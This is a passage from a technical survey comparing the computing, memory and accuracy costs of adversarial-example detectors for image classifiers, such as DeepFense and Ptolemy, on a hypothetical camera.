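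Other designs use a separate large network, which makes it easier to replace the classifier. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, it takes 9.1 milliseconds per image in batches of 64. That average would be fast enough for the camera, but the camera needs more than two seconds to capture 64 frames, and a frame processed on its own may take longer than 9.1 milliseconds. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) runs a CLIP-like image encoder on four versions of every image, or on one in a reduced configuration. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) needs only one ResNet pass but takes 120 milliseconds per image, so the camera could check only every fourth frame.

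*FeatureLens* (2025) instead uses classifiers with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters that work on 51 measurements of the image. They were 97.8 to 99.75% accurate on attacks from the training set and 86 to 99.6% accurate on other attacks.

According to *Learning to Verify* (2026), detection can be as difficult as classifying the adversarial images correctly if the attacker knows the detector. The strongest result against an adaptive attack in *A Few Large Shifts* came from pairing its detector with an adversarially trained classifier. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this system withstood the attack on 93% of the images that the classifier originally classified correctly, compared with 21 to 23% for the detector with an ordinary classifier.

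## DeepFense: copies of the classifier and sparse coding on an FPGA

*DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017), from the University of California San Diego, checks each image with up to 16 full-sized copies of the protected model, whereas GERALT reduces the computation needed for detection by using networks smaller than the classifier. The paper also presents a design tool that calculates how many copies fit into the available time and chip capacity.

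DeepFense is a hybrid defence because it combines neural networks with classical statistics. Its latent defenders are retrained copies of the classifier. DeepFense reduces the dimension of their features by principal component analysis and compares the result with a Gaussian model of each class. Its input defender examines the pixels by sparse coding, a signal-processing method, and contains no neural network. DeepFense's computational demands still resemble those of a DNN-based defence, because the copies account for nearly all the arithmetic.

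A classifier's limited training images cover only part of its high-dimensional feature space, and Rouhani and colleagues suspect that adversarial examples exist because attackers can exploit the rest. DeepFense's defenders therefore learn where harmless images lie in that space and flag anything that falls elsewhere.

### Latent defenders

A latent defender starts with the same layers and weights as the protected model. Rouhani and colleagues choose a layer to check, typically the second to last, and scale its output, the feature vector f(x), to length 1. They then continue training the copy with an extra term in its error function:

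γ · [‖C_y − f(x)‖² − Σ_{i≠y} ‖C_i − f(x)‖² + Σ_i (‖C_i‖ − 1)²]

Here y is the correct class of the image x, C_i is the centre of class i, and γ is 0.01. The first part pulls each image towards the centre of its own class, and the second pushes it away from the other centres. The third keeps the centres close to length 1, because otherwise training could lower the error without limit by moving them further apart. Training with all three parts gives each class a compact cluster, with few harmless images between the clusters.

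Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the features of harmless images vary most and drops the others. DeepFense keeps enough directions to preserve over 99% of the variation. For the MNIST network, this reduces 500 features to 10.

For each new image, the defender measures how far its features lie from the centre of the class that the protected model predicted. Suppose there are two features, and the centre is (1, 0) for stop signs and (0, 1) for speed limits. A harmless stop sign at (0.96, 0.28) is 0.28 from its centre. An attacked stop sign that the protected model classifies as a speed limit might have features (0.8, 0.6) in the copy. It is 0.89 from the speed-limit centre, so a threshold of 0.4 would detect it.

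The user sets the threshold through a "security parameter". At 1%, 1% of the harmless training images exceed the threshold. New harmless images exceed it more often, and a single MNIST defender at this setting flagged 2.9% of harmless test images.

Copies with the same origin tend to make the same mistakes, so Rouhani and colleagues train them in sequence. For each training image, they compute the change that would move it away from its centre in the first defender, and train the second defender on the changed image. The second defender learns to recognise images that would mislead the first, so an attacker needs a larger change to fool both. This step comes close to adversarial training with a one-step attack, although Rouhani and colleagues stress that they train the defenders without adversarial examples.

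### The input defender

An attacker could try to move an image all the way to the centre of the wrong cluster, but this usually takes a larger perturbation, which the input defender may detect in the pixels.

For each class, the input defender has a dictionary, a matrix D whose columns are typical image patches. A patch of 8×8 pixels is a column of 64 numbers. To learn the dictionary, Rouhani and colleagues collect patches from the training images of the class in a matrix Z and solve

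minimise over D and V: ½‖Z − DV‖² + λ‖V‖₁,

where V says how much of each column goes into each patch. The second term favours solutions in which most entries of V are zero, so each patch becomes a sum of a few columns. An earlier version of the paper, *CuRTAIL* (2017), used 225 columns per class and 30 random patches from each training image.

The defender rebuilds a new patch using orthogonal matching pursuit. The algorithm first finds the column most similar to the patch and subtracts the best multiple of it. It then finds the column most similar to the remainder, or residual, and recalculates the coefficients of both columns together by least squares. After k rounds, the patch is a combination of k columns plus a residual that those columns cannot represent.

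For example, a dictionary for four-pixel patches might have two columns, ½(1, 1, 1, 1) for an even surface and ½(1, 1, −1, −1) for an edge. A harmless patch with the values 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 is exactly 1.0 times the first column plus 0.8 times the second. If an attacker changes it to 0.96, 0.84, 0.16 and 0.04, the defender finds the same combination and rebuilds the original patch. The residual is the perturbation, (0.06, −0.06, 0.06, −0.06).

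The defender expresses the error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(MAX) − 10 · log₁₀(MSE),

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. The attacked patch has an MSE of 0.0036 and a PSNR of 24.4 decibels. The defender flags an image if its PSNR is lower than that of nearly all harmless images in the predicted class.

Real photographs contain fine texture that, like a perturbation, cannot be reproduced with a few dictionary columns, so the error from a small perturbation is hard to distinguish from ordinary reconstruction error. Even on MNIST, the input defender mainly helped against changes of more than 0.25 per pixel, and a latent defender was enough for smaller ones.

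### Merging the votes

Each defender n casts a vote d_n, which is 1 for "adversarial" and 0 for "harmless". DeepFense combines the votes by a rule called noisy-OR:

P(adversarial) = 1 − Π_n (1 − P_n)^{d_n}, with P_n = M_true / (M_true + M_false)

P_n is the probability that an image is adversarial if defender n has flagged it. Rouhani and colleagues estimate it by running known attacks on some training images and counting how many adversarial images (M_true) and harmless images (M_false) the defender flags. DeepFense raises an alarm if the combined probability is at least 0.5.

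With P₁ = 0.4 and P₂ = 0.3, neither defender could raise an alarm alone, but together they give 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, which is enough. Such low values are unlikely in practice. If the test contains equal numbers of adversarial and harmless images, P_n exceeds 0.5 for every defender that flags more adversarial images than harmless ones. A single vote is then enough, and the rule becomes an ordinary OR. Each additional copy can therefore catch more attacks, but it can also add false alarms and cannot cancel those raised by other copies.

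### One forward pass per copy

According to CuRTAIL, a latent defender requires as much computation as one forward pass of the protected model. PCA adds almost nothing, because it is equivalent to one small layer at the end of the copy. With N copies, the total is therefore N + 1 forward passes, plus the input defender's computation. The smallest configuration, with one defender of each kind, takes about twice as long as the classifier alone.

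On a single accelerator, the camera could run two copies per frame, for a total of 30 milliseconds. Sixteen copies would raise the total to 170 milliseconds, or about six frames a second. The copies also need more memory traffic than the repeated passes in feature squeezing, because retraining gives each copy its own weights. Sixteen copies of ResNet-50 occupy 1.6 gigabytes, and an accelerator that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need 173 milliseconds just to fetch the weights of all 17 networks.

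For orthogonal matching pursuit, Rouhani and colleagues estimate a computing time of

β · n · (k·l + k²)

clock cycles per patch, where n is the number of values in the patch, l the number of columns in the dictionary, k the number of rounds and β the number of cycles per operation. With n = 64, l = 256 and k = 5, this comes to 64 × (1,280 + 25) = 83,520 operations. A 224×224 colour image has 2,352 such patches if they do not overlap and each covers one colour channel. The total is 196 million operations, or 4.8% of a ResNet-50 pass. Changing the patch size would not change this total, because larger patches are fewer in proportion.

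The input defender thus needs far less arithmetic than a single copy, but it must wait for the classifier's prediction to choose its dictionary. The copies can run at the same time as the classifier because they read the raw image and need the predicted class only at the end, to choose the centre for the comparison. The input defender could avoid the wait by trying the dictionaries of all classes, which is feasible for ten digits. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this would take 196 billion operations, the equivalent of 48 ResNet-50 passes.

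The camera could sensibly run the classifier first and then the two copies, while another processor does the sparse coding. That processor would have 23 milliseconds per frame. At the DeepFense chips' clock speed of 150 megahertz, it would have to complete about 57 operations per cycle. Patches are independent, so it can process many at once, but the rounds for each patch must run in sequence. The search for the best column is a matrix-vector product, which suits an accelerator, but choosing the maximum and solving the least-squares problem often do not suit one.

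### Fitting the defenders onto an FPGA

Rouhani and colleagues chose an FPGA because they could give each of these steps its own circuit. The sparse-coding circuit adds products in a tree, so many additions happen at once. It never calculates the final coefficients of the columns, because the decision depends only on the size of the residual.

An FPGA has a fixed number of DSP units, small blocks that each perform multiply-accumulate operations, and a fixed amount of on-chip memory. The design tool decides how many defenders to build (N_def) and how many processing units to give each of them (N_PU). It maximises robustness within three limits:

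- T_def ≤ T_u
- N_def × N_PU × DSP_PU ≤ R_u
- N_PU × [max size(W_i) + max(|X_i| + |X_{i+1}|)] ≤ M_u

The first constraint keeps the slowest defender's time below the user's limit T_u. The second keeps the number of DSP units within the budget R_u, where each processing unit uses DSP_PU of them. The third requires the on-chip memory M_u to hold the largest layer's weights W_i and the largest pair of layer input X_i and output X_{i+1}. The tool subtracts the input defender's fixed needs, then tries every value of N_PU and calculates how many defenders each one allows.

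Suppose a chip has 800 DSP units, each processing unit uses 20 of them, and a defender with one processing unit takes 5 milliseconds. The chip then has room for 40 processing units. If the work divides evenly and the time limit is 0.7 milliseconds, each defender needs 8 processing units and finishes in 0.63 milliseconds, so five defenders fit. With a limit of 1 millisecond, each defender needs only 5 processing units, so eight defenders fit. The tool can also run defenders one after another if the chip is too small for all of them.

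None of the three limits concerns false positives. A user who asks for the most robust design gets as many defenders as the chip can hold, even though each one may add false positives.

The memory limit would be a problem for the camera. The largest layer of ResNet-50 has 2.4 million weights, and the largest input-output pair has about 1.0 million values. At four bytes per number, a single processing unit would need 13.5 megabytes, but the larger of the two FPGAs in the experiments has only about 7.6 megabytes of block memory. The design would have to use smaller number formats or split layers into parts.

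### FPGA against embedded CPU and GPU

Rouhani and colleagues compared two FPGA boards, a small Xilinx Zynq and a larger Xilinx UltraScale, with two Nvidia Jetson boards for embedded systems. On SVHN, a set of 32×32 photographs of house numbers, for example, the UltraScale could run eight defenders at 1,400 images a second, while the ARM processor of the Jetson TX2 could run only one at that speed. Going from one defender to eight raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.96.

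The SVHN network uses about 5.4 million MACs per image, so running eight copies at 1,400 images a second takes 61 billion MACs a second. That rate would allow only 15 ResNet-50 passes a second, half of what the camera needs without any defence.

They also measured how many images each board processed per second and watt, using one latent and one input defender. The table shows how many times more the FPGAs achieved than the Jetson boards, on average:

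| Compared with | Zynq | UltraScale |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson TK1, CPU only | 38× | 193× |
| Jetson TX2, CPU only | 6.2× | 31.7× |
| Jetson TK1, CPU and GPU | 9× | 45.7× |
| Jetson TX2, CPU and GPU | 2.74× | 41.5× |

The UltraScale is about five times as efficient as the Zynq in the first three rows, but fifteen times as efficient in the last. The boards are the same in every row, so one of the last two figures is probably wrong. At the usual fivefold ratio, the UltraScale would be about 14 times as efficient as the TX2 with its GPU.

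The power figures for the FPGAs are estimates from the design software. Small networks also tend to leave much of a GPU idle, so the gap might be narrower for a network like ResNet-50. Efficient hardware does not lower the defence's relative overhead, because an FPGA can reduce the energy used by the classifier as well as by each copy. Adding one copy still roughly doubles the total.

### Small datasets, mostly unsuspecting attackers

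In most tests, the attacker knew the protected model but not the defenders. CuRTAIL gives the false-positive rates at which one latent and one input defender together caught 95% of adversarial examples:

| Dataset | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.1% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 26.8% | 8.1% | 7.9% |

The ten ImageNet classes, which include a fish, a beetle, a water tower and a paper towel, are easy to tell apart. Even so, raising the detection rate for the fast gradient sign method from 95% to 98% increased false positives to 60.7%.

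More copies help on the harder datasets but require more computation. In a companion article, *Safe Machine Learning and Defeating Adversarial Attacks*, Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues (2018) report AUCs of at least 0.989 on MNIST and between 0.907 and 0.966 on CIFAR-10, both with 16 latent defenders. On ImageNet, the largest dataset, they used only one because of the computation involved, and the AUC was between 0.820 and 0.908.

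### Sixteen copies against an adaptive attack

Rouhani and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows all the latent defenders and uses the Carlini-Wagner attack to fool them together with the classifier. They report this test for MNIST, with the security parameter at 1% and at 5%. The times in the second column are for the camera with ResNet-50 and one accelerator:

| Latent defenders | Camera time per frame | Attacks stopped (1%) | False positives (1%) | Attacks stopped (5%) | False positives (5%) |
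|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 43% | 2.9% | 46% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 30 ms | 53% | 4.4% | 63% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 50 ms | 64% | 6.1% | 69% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 90 ms | 65% | 7.8% | 81% | 21.9% |
| 16 | 170 ms | 66% | 8.4% | 84% | 27.6% |

At the 1% setting, nearly all the benefit comes from the first four copies. The next twelve raise the share of attacks stopped by only two percentage points and more than triple the computing time. At the 5% setting, additional copies keep helping, but false positives also rise quickly.

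A defender can also reduce computation by accepting more false alarms. Two copies at 5% stop 63% of attacks, almost as many as four copies at 1%. They take 30 milliseconds instead of 50 but flag 11.2% of harmless images instead of 6.1%.

If 16 defenders each flagged 2.9% of harmless images independently, together they would flag 38%. The measured rate is 8.4%, so the copies must mostly flag the same harmless images. This overlap limits false alarms but suggests that the copies remain quite similar despite the chained training.

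Even a false-alarm rate of 8.4% is high in practice. The camera would raise about 9,100 false alarms an hour at that rate, and about 29,800 at 27.6%. If one frame in a thousand were adversarial, 16 defenders at the 5% setting would catch 91 of 108 attacks each hour, but only about 0.3% of alarms would be real. An operator could not check them all, and a car could not brake at every alarm and still drive normally.

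The rates would also be a problem for reading digits, the task in the test. Suppose a bank reads eight-digit account numbers and rejects any number in which the defence flags a digit. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 8.4% would make the bank reject about half of all harmless account numbers, and a rate of 27.6% would make it reject 92%. Rouhani and colleagues emphasise that DeepFense leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but the bank cannot use a correct label that the defence has rejected.

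The share of attacks stopped may also overstate the protection, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) cites a guideline by Carlini and colleagues that attacks without such a limit should have a 100% success rate, so the meaningful measure is how much distortion they need. By that standard, an incomplete search probably explains why 34% of attacks failed against 16 defenders at the 1% setting. The successful attacks needed 1.38 times the distortion of an attack on the undefended classifier at that setting, and 1.57 times at the 5% setting.

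For comparison, Rouhani and colleagues list MagNet, which stopped 1% of attacks and required 1.37 times the distortion. At the 1% setting, 16 copies required hardly more distortion than MagNet's few small autoencoders, but MagNet faced a weaker attacker, who knew the method but not the exact networks.

The adaptive test left out the input defender because it has no simple gradient. Rouhani and colleagues argue that the input defender would catch heavily distorted images, so the complete system may be stronger than the results in the table. But an attacker could probably include the input defender in the attack. Once matching pursuit has chosen its columns, the rebuilt patch is a linear function of the received one, so the attacker can hold the columns fixed to compute a gradient, then rerun matching pursuit to update them as the attack proceeds.

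### Later tests of the method

Rouhani and colleagues published their code in 2018 and invited others to attack it. No one appears to have published an independent adaptive attack on the complete system. The journal version of *CuRTAIL* (2020) extends the team's own evaluation and reports adaptive attacks in which the attacker knows the model and its defenders, with tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Unified Architectural Support for Secure and Robust Deep Learning* (2020) applies the idea of a design tool to a broader accelerator, which also looks for hidden backdoors in the model and protects it against unauthorised use.

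Gan and colleagues re-measured the cost of DeepFense by rebuilding it with 1, 8 and 16 copies to protect ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a simulated accelerator with 400 multiply-accumulate units. They compared it with several variants of their own detector, which uses the classifier's activations instead of running additional networks. Their fastest variant added 89% less delay and 59% less energy than DeepFense with a single copy.

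That variant also had an AUC 0.11 higher on average than DeepFense with 16 copies. But Gan and colleagues took DeepFense's detection results from the original publication and re-measured only its time and energy. They also describe their version as a best-effort reimplementation. DeepFense spreads its copies over the parallel circuits of an FPGA, which it is less able to do on an accelerator with a single array of arithmetic units.

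## Ptolemy: a random forest that reads the classifier's activations

DeepFense runs at least one additional copy of the classifier on every image. Ptolemy, the detector by Gan and colleagues, avoids this by examining the activations that the protected model computes anyway, so the model runs only once per image (m = 1 in the cost formula). A random forest then classifies the activations as normal or abnormal. Because a random forest is a classical method, Ptolemy is a hybrid defence, unlike the small neural detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to a classifier.

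Detectors of this kind need the least computation when they use only the output probabilities. *Learning to Verify* notes that scores based on these probabilities need no additional feature extraction but may miss adversarial images that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. Intermediate layers contain more information, but reading them takes time. ResNet-50's convolutional layers produce about 11 million values for a 224×224 image, or 44 megabytes at four bytes each. Writing them all to DRAM at 10 gigabytes a second takes 4.4 milliseconds, and the detector then has to read them back. If the detector uses only the average of each channel, it needs about 27,000 values, or 0.1 megabytes.

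### SafetyNet: a support vector machine on rounded activations

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, start from the hypothesis that adversarial images produce unusual combinations of activations in the classifier's late layers. Their detector rounds each activation to two or four levels and passes the resulting code c to a support vector machine:

f(c) = Σ_i α_i y_i exp(−‖c − c_i‖² / 2σ²) + b

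The c_i are the support vectors, which are codes of training examples that the machine stores for comparison. Each has a class y_i (harmless or adversarial) and a learned weight α_i. The width σ determines how close a code must be to a support vector for that vector to influence the result, and b is a constant.

With two levels, the squared distance between two codes is the number of bits that differ. The layer that SafetyNet reads in VGG19, a 19-layer classifier, has 4,096 neurons, so each code takes 512 bytes. If the SVM kept 10,000 support vectors, they would occupy 5 megabytes, and each image would need 41 million bit comparisons, about 0.2% of VGG19's MAC count.

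However, the number of support vectors depends on the training data. *FADER* (2020) points out that designers of such detectors cannot set this number in advance, and that comparing an image with many stored examples at several layers makes classification much slower. *FADER* replaces the support vector machines with small networks that have a fixed number of reference points.

### Nearest neighbours need too much memory

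*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) compares each new image with the whole training set, using saved outputs from every layer for every training image. At each layer, it finds the 75 training images with the most similar activations. It then counts how many of these neighbours, over all layers, have a different label from the one being tested, and compares this count with the counts for 750 held-out harmless images. If only 2% of those images have at least as many disagreeing neighbours, the label being tested has a credibility of 0.02 and the image is suspicious.

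The method can also correct labels, because an attacked image often still has neighbours of the right class in the early layers. On photographs of house numbers, it raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 4.7% to 80.5%, but accuracy reached only 17.9% under an iterative gradient attack. Accuracy on harmless images hardly changed.

Storage makes the method impractical for the camera. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and ResNet-50's last hidden layer has 2,048 values after averaging. Saving this layer alone takes

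1.28 million × 2,048 × 4 bytes = 10.5 gigabytes,

about 100 times as much as the classifier's weights. Saving all the activations would take 57 terabytes. Comparing an image with every stored vector of the last layer needs 2.6 billion MACs, less than one ResNet-50 pass, but reading the vectors at 10 gigabytes a second takes more than a second. Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar vectors so that the search has to examine only a few of them. This saves time, but the device must still store the vectors.

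Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use a random sample of only 100 training images. For each layer, they estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances r₁ to r_k between the new image and its k nearest neighbours in the sample, where k is 20 or 30:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k)]⁻¹

When k is 4, distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, and distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away. Ma and colleagues expect this for adversarial images, because a perturbation can move an image in many directions in which harmless images do not vary. A logistic regression combines the LID values from all layers.

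On CIFAR-10, the method reached an AUC of 98.9% against the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 82.4% against a single-step attack. If it uses complete activations, those for 100 reference images on ResNet-50 take up 4.4 gigabytes of memory, which an accelerator would need 0.44 seconds to read.

### Mahalanobis distance replaces the examples with statistics

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, store no training examples at all. For each layer they check, they keep the mean activations μ_c of every class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary within a class. The score of an image with activations f(x) is

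M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The distance measures each deviation relative to normal variation. If one feature normally varies by 0.1 and another by 1, a deviation of 0.5 in the first adds 25 to the squared distance, but the same deviation in the second adds only 0.25.

For the 2,048 averaged values of ResNet-50's last hidden layer, Σ⁻¹ has 4.2 million entries. Multiplying by it for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take as much arithmetic as a ResNet-50 pass. The detector can avoid this by factoring the matrix as Σ⁻¹ = WᵀW and storing Wμ_c instead of μ_c. Each image then needs one matrix-vector product, Wf(x), with 4.2 million MACs, plus 2 million operations for the distances, which together come to 0.15% of a ResNet-50 pass. The matrix and the means take up 25 megabytes, so fetching them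 takes 2.5 milliseconds. Adding the outputs of the three earlier stages increases these figures by about half.

Lee and colleagues report an AUC of 95.8% against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNet, compared with 82.2% for LID. When they trained both detectors only on the fast gradient sign method, the AUCs were 93.9% and 77.5%. These results include an optional step that changes the image slightly to improve its score. This step makes the method far slower because it requires a gradient and another forward pass for every layer checked. Even for one layer, the camera would need a forward pass, a backward pass and a second forward pass, so the overhead would be at least 3×. An accelerator built only for inference may not be able to compute the gradient.

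The step may not help enough to justify its overhead. In a test on photographs from an unfamiliar dataset rather than adversarial examples, it raised the AUC only from 98.4% to 99.1%. Lee and colleagues do not report this comparison for adversarial examples in their main results.

### Activation paths

Ptolemy records which neurons contributed most to a prediction and checks whether they are the usual ones for the predicted class. Gan and colleagues compare this with tracing which parts of a program run for a given input. Ptolemy does not store training examples or class means.

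A neuron's value is a sum of products, one for each neuron that feeds into it. Gan and colleagues call these products partial sums. Ptolemy starts at the output neuron of the predicted class, sorts its partial sums and selects the smallest set that adds up to at least a fraction θ of the neuron's value. The input neurons that contribute these partial sums are considered important. For example, if the value is 1.0 and the partial sums are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first input neuron is important at θ = 0.5, while the first three are important at θ = 0.9. Ptolemy repeats this for each important neuron, layer by layer, back to the image.

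The result is an activation path P(x), a string of bits with a 1 for every important neuron. Before deployment, Ptolemy builds a class path P_c for each class by combining the paths of correctly classified training images. A neuron is on the class path if it is on at least one of these paths. After about 100 images, further ones add few neurons. The similarity between an image and its predicted class is the share of the image's path that lies on the class path:

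S = |P(x) AND P_c| / |P(x)|,

where the bars count the 1s. If an ordinary stop sign has 1,000 important neurons and 900 of them are on the stop-sign path, S is 0.9. An attacked stop sign with the label "speed limit" might share only 600 neurons with the speed-limit path, so S would be 0.6.

The random forest uses the similarity to classify an input as adversarial or benign. It has 100 trees with an average depth of 12. For AlexNet, it needs about 2,000 operations, which a microcontroller completes in microseconds. Almost all of Ptolemy's computation goes into extracting the path.

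The method works only if the network uses different neurons for different classes. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the class paths of ten randomly chosen classes overlapped by 37.6% on average. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include similar animals, the average was 61.2%. Raising θ makes the paths longer and increases their overlap, so longer paths do not always improve detection.

### Forward or backward, cumulative or absolute

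The basic algorithm cannot start until the network has predicted a class, and it then needs the partial sums from every layer. Each MAC produces one partial sum, so storing all 4.1 billion for ResNet-50 at two bytes each would take 8.2 gigabytes per image. Gan and colleagues estimate that the basic algorithm increases memory use by a factor of 9 to 420, depending on the network.

The algorithm adds at most 30% more arithmetic for AlexNet with θ = 0.9, because fewer than 5% of neurons are important. But sorting is much harder to parallelize than multiplication. In software alone, the algorithm has an overhead of 15.4× on AlexNet and 50.7× on ResNet-50. At that rate, the camera would need half a second per frame.

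Gan and colleagues offer three ways to reduce this cost:

- **Extraction direction.** Forward extraction ranks a layer's outputs by size as soon as the layer is finished and marks the largest as important. It doesn't need the predicted class, so it can process one layer while the accelerator computes the next. Backward extraction cannot overlap with inference.
- **Type of threshold.** The cumulative threshold θ requires sorting and adding. An absolute threshold φ instead compares each partial sum with a fixed number as soon as the accelerator computes it, and stores a single bit. This works in either direction.
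- **Choice of layers.** Ptolemy can extract the path from only the last few layers.

Forward extraction shortens the delay but does not reduce the amount of work, so it saves little energy. It may also select less relevant neurons, because a large activation does not necessarily influence the final label.

### The compiler and the chip

A programmer describes the detector in Python and can choose a different threshold for each layer. The compiler orders the instructions to run as many steps as possible in parallel. With forward extraction, it starts the inference of layer j + 1 before the extraction of layer j. Within a layer, it sorts the partial sums of one neuron while adding up those of another.

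The compiler also reduces memory use by adding computation. Backward extraction uses fewer than 5% of the partial sums, so the chip discards them all during inference and later recomputes those it needs. With this change, the most memory-intensive variant needs an extra 12.8 megabytes of DRAM for AlexNet, 17.6 for ResNet-18 and 148 for VGG19. The variants with absolute thresholds need 1.6, 2.2 and 18.5 megabytes for the same networks. The additional DRAM traffic is below 0.1%.

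These figures cannot include the class paths for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. AlexNet has roughly half a million neurons, so its class paths would take about 60 megabytes without compression. ResNet-50's would take 1.4 gigabytes, almost 14 times as much as its weights. The camera would have to store every path but read only the one for the predicted class, and reading it takes 0.14 milliseconds.

Gan and colleagues designed the hardware as an extension of an ordinary accelerator with 400 multiply-accumulate units and 1.5 megabytes of on-chip memory. Each unit gains a circuit that compares partial sums with a threshold. A new block, the path constructor, contains two sorting units, a circuit that merges sorted lists, and logic for building and comparing paths. The random forest runs on the microcontroller that such chips usually already have.

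The additions increase the chip area by 5.2%, or 0.08 square millimetres in a 15-nanometre process. Memory accounts for 3.9 percentage points, the changes to the arithmetic units for 0.4 and other logic for 0.9. The increase is 6.4% for a larger accelerator with 1,024 units. Gan and colleagues derived the chip's area from a detailed circuit design and its speed and energy use from a simulator, without manufacturing it.

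### Overhead and accuracy of the four variants

Gan and colleagues tested four variants. BwCu extracts backward with cumulative thresholds, BwAb extracts backward with absolute thresholds and FwAb extracts forward with absolute thresholds. Hybrid extracts backward, with absolute thresholds in the first half of the network and cumulative ones in the second. The last column of the table applies the ResNet-18 overhead to the camera's 10-millisecond pass:

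| Variant | AlexNet latency | AlexNet energy | ResNet-18 latency | ResNet-18 energy | Camera time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BwCu | 12.3× | 7.7× | 195.4× | 105.9× | 1,954 ms |
| Hybrid | 1.7× | 1.4× | 47.3× | 36.1× | 473 ms |
| BwAb | 1.2× | 1.1× | 3.2× | 2.0× | 32 ms |
| FwAb | 1.02× | 1.16× | 2.1× | about 2× | 21 ms |

The 2% overhead that Gan and colleagues highlight is for FwAb on AlexNet, which has eight layers. On ResNet-18, FwAb doubles the time, because deeper networks have a larger number of important neurons and extracting them takes too long to overlap fully with inference. ResNet-50 is deeper still, so the camera might need more than 21 milliseconds. The simulated accelerator would also be too slow for the camera even without a defence. Its 400 units perform 100 billion MACs a second, so one ResNet-50 pass takes at least 41 milliseconds.

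On AlexNet, the basic algorithm, BwCu, still has an overhead of 12.3× on dedicated hardware, not far below the 15.4× in software, although the settings and baselines may differ. Absolute thresholds and forward extraction reduce the overhead far more than the hardware alone.

BwCu reached an average AUC of 0.94 on AlexNet over five ordinary attacks. The threshold θ affects both its accuracy and its overhead:

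| Measure | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Latency | 4.7× | 12.3× | 25.7× |
| Energy | 2.9× | 7.7× | 15.6× |

Gan and colleagues compared Ptolemy with EP, an earlier path-based detector that takes about as long as BwCu. On AlexNet, the three backward variants exceeded EP's AUC by up to 0.02, while FwAb fell 0.03 short. On ResNet-18, every variant was at most 0.01 below EP. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, BwCu's AUC was 0.900 and EP's was 0.898.

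Restricting BwCu to AlexNet's last three layers cuts its latency overhead from 12.3× to 1.1×, with a similarly small energy overhead, and detection is virtually as accurate as with all eight layers. This version is both faster and more accurate than BwAb. Gan and colleagues report similar trends for ResNet-18 but give no figures. For FwAb, leaving out early layers saves up to 8.4% of the energy but does not reduce latency, because most of the extraction already runs alongside inference.

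Gan and colleagues report only the AUC for most of these tests, so readers can't calculate how many false alarms the camera would raise. The exception is a test on DenseNet, in which Ptolemy detected every adversarial example without a false alarm, but they don't describe this test in detail.

### An adaptive attack on Ptolemy

An attacker who knows Ptolemy would want an adversarial image whose path resembles that of a harmless image from the wrong class. Sorting and thresholds have no useful gradient, so Gan and colleagues used a substitute. They chose a harmless image x_t from another class and used PGD to find the change δ that minimises

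Σ_i ‖z_i(x + δ) − z_i(x_t)‖²,

where z_i are the activations of layer i. If all the activations match, the paths match too. They tried five such target images for each attacked image and kept the result with the smallest remaining difference.

All the resulting images fooled AlexNet. Ptolemy detected them less reliably than ordinary adversarial examples, and its accuracy fell as the attack matched more layers, but Gan and colleagues conclude that it still defends effectively. The attack did not limit the size of the perturbation. The mean squared error averaged 0.007 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to changing every value by about 21/255. Many studies allow at most 8/255.

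This attack probably underestimates what an attacker could do, because it tries to reproduce the exact value of every activation in an unrelated photograph, while Ptolemy checks only which neurons are important. The attacker could instead replace each threshold with a smooth curve and optimise the similarity S directly, as BPDA does for rounding. Gan and colleagues tried to enforce the path itself through a limited exhaustive search, but this distorted the images beyond recognition, and they left smarter search methods to future work. No one appears to have published an independent attack on Ptolemy.

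A detector that reads only three layers may also be easier to evade, because the attacker has fewer activations to control. Gan and colleagues ran their adaptive attack on BwCu and FwAb but did not report a separate result for the three-layer version, which has the best balance of accuracy and speed on AlexNet.

### Attacks on the forerunners, and the replies

Lu and colleagues attacked SafetyNet with smooth substitutes for both the rounding and the support vector machine. On ImageNet, between 13% and 45% of the adversarial images fooled the classifier and escaped the detector, depending on the attack. For Metzen and colleagues' detector subnetwork, the range was 21% to 100%. Lu and colleagues also tried rejecting every image for which the classifier's second choice was at least half as probable as its first. This lowered SafetyNet's range to 2–23%, but the rule rejects 11% of harmless images,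 which would be about 11,900 of the camera's frames an hour.

They attribute SafetyNet's resistance partly to how poorly the smooth substitute matches the real detector. A better substitute could therefore weaken that resistance, as happened with the image filters that relied on rounding.

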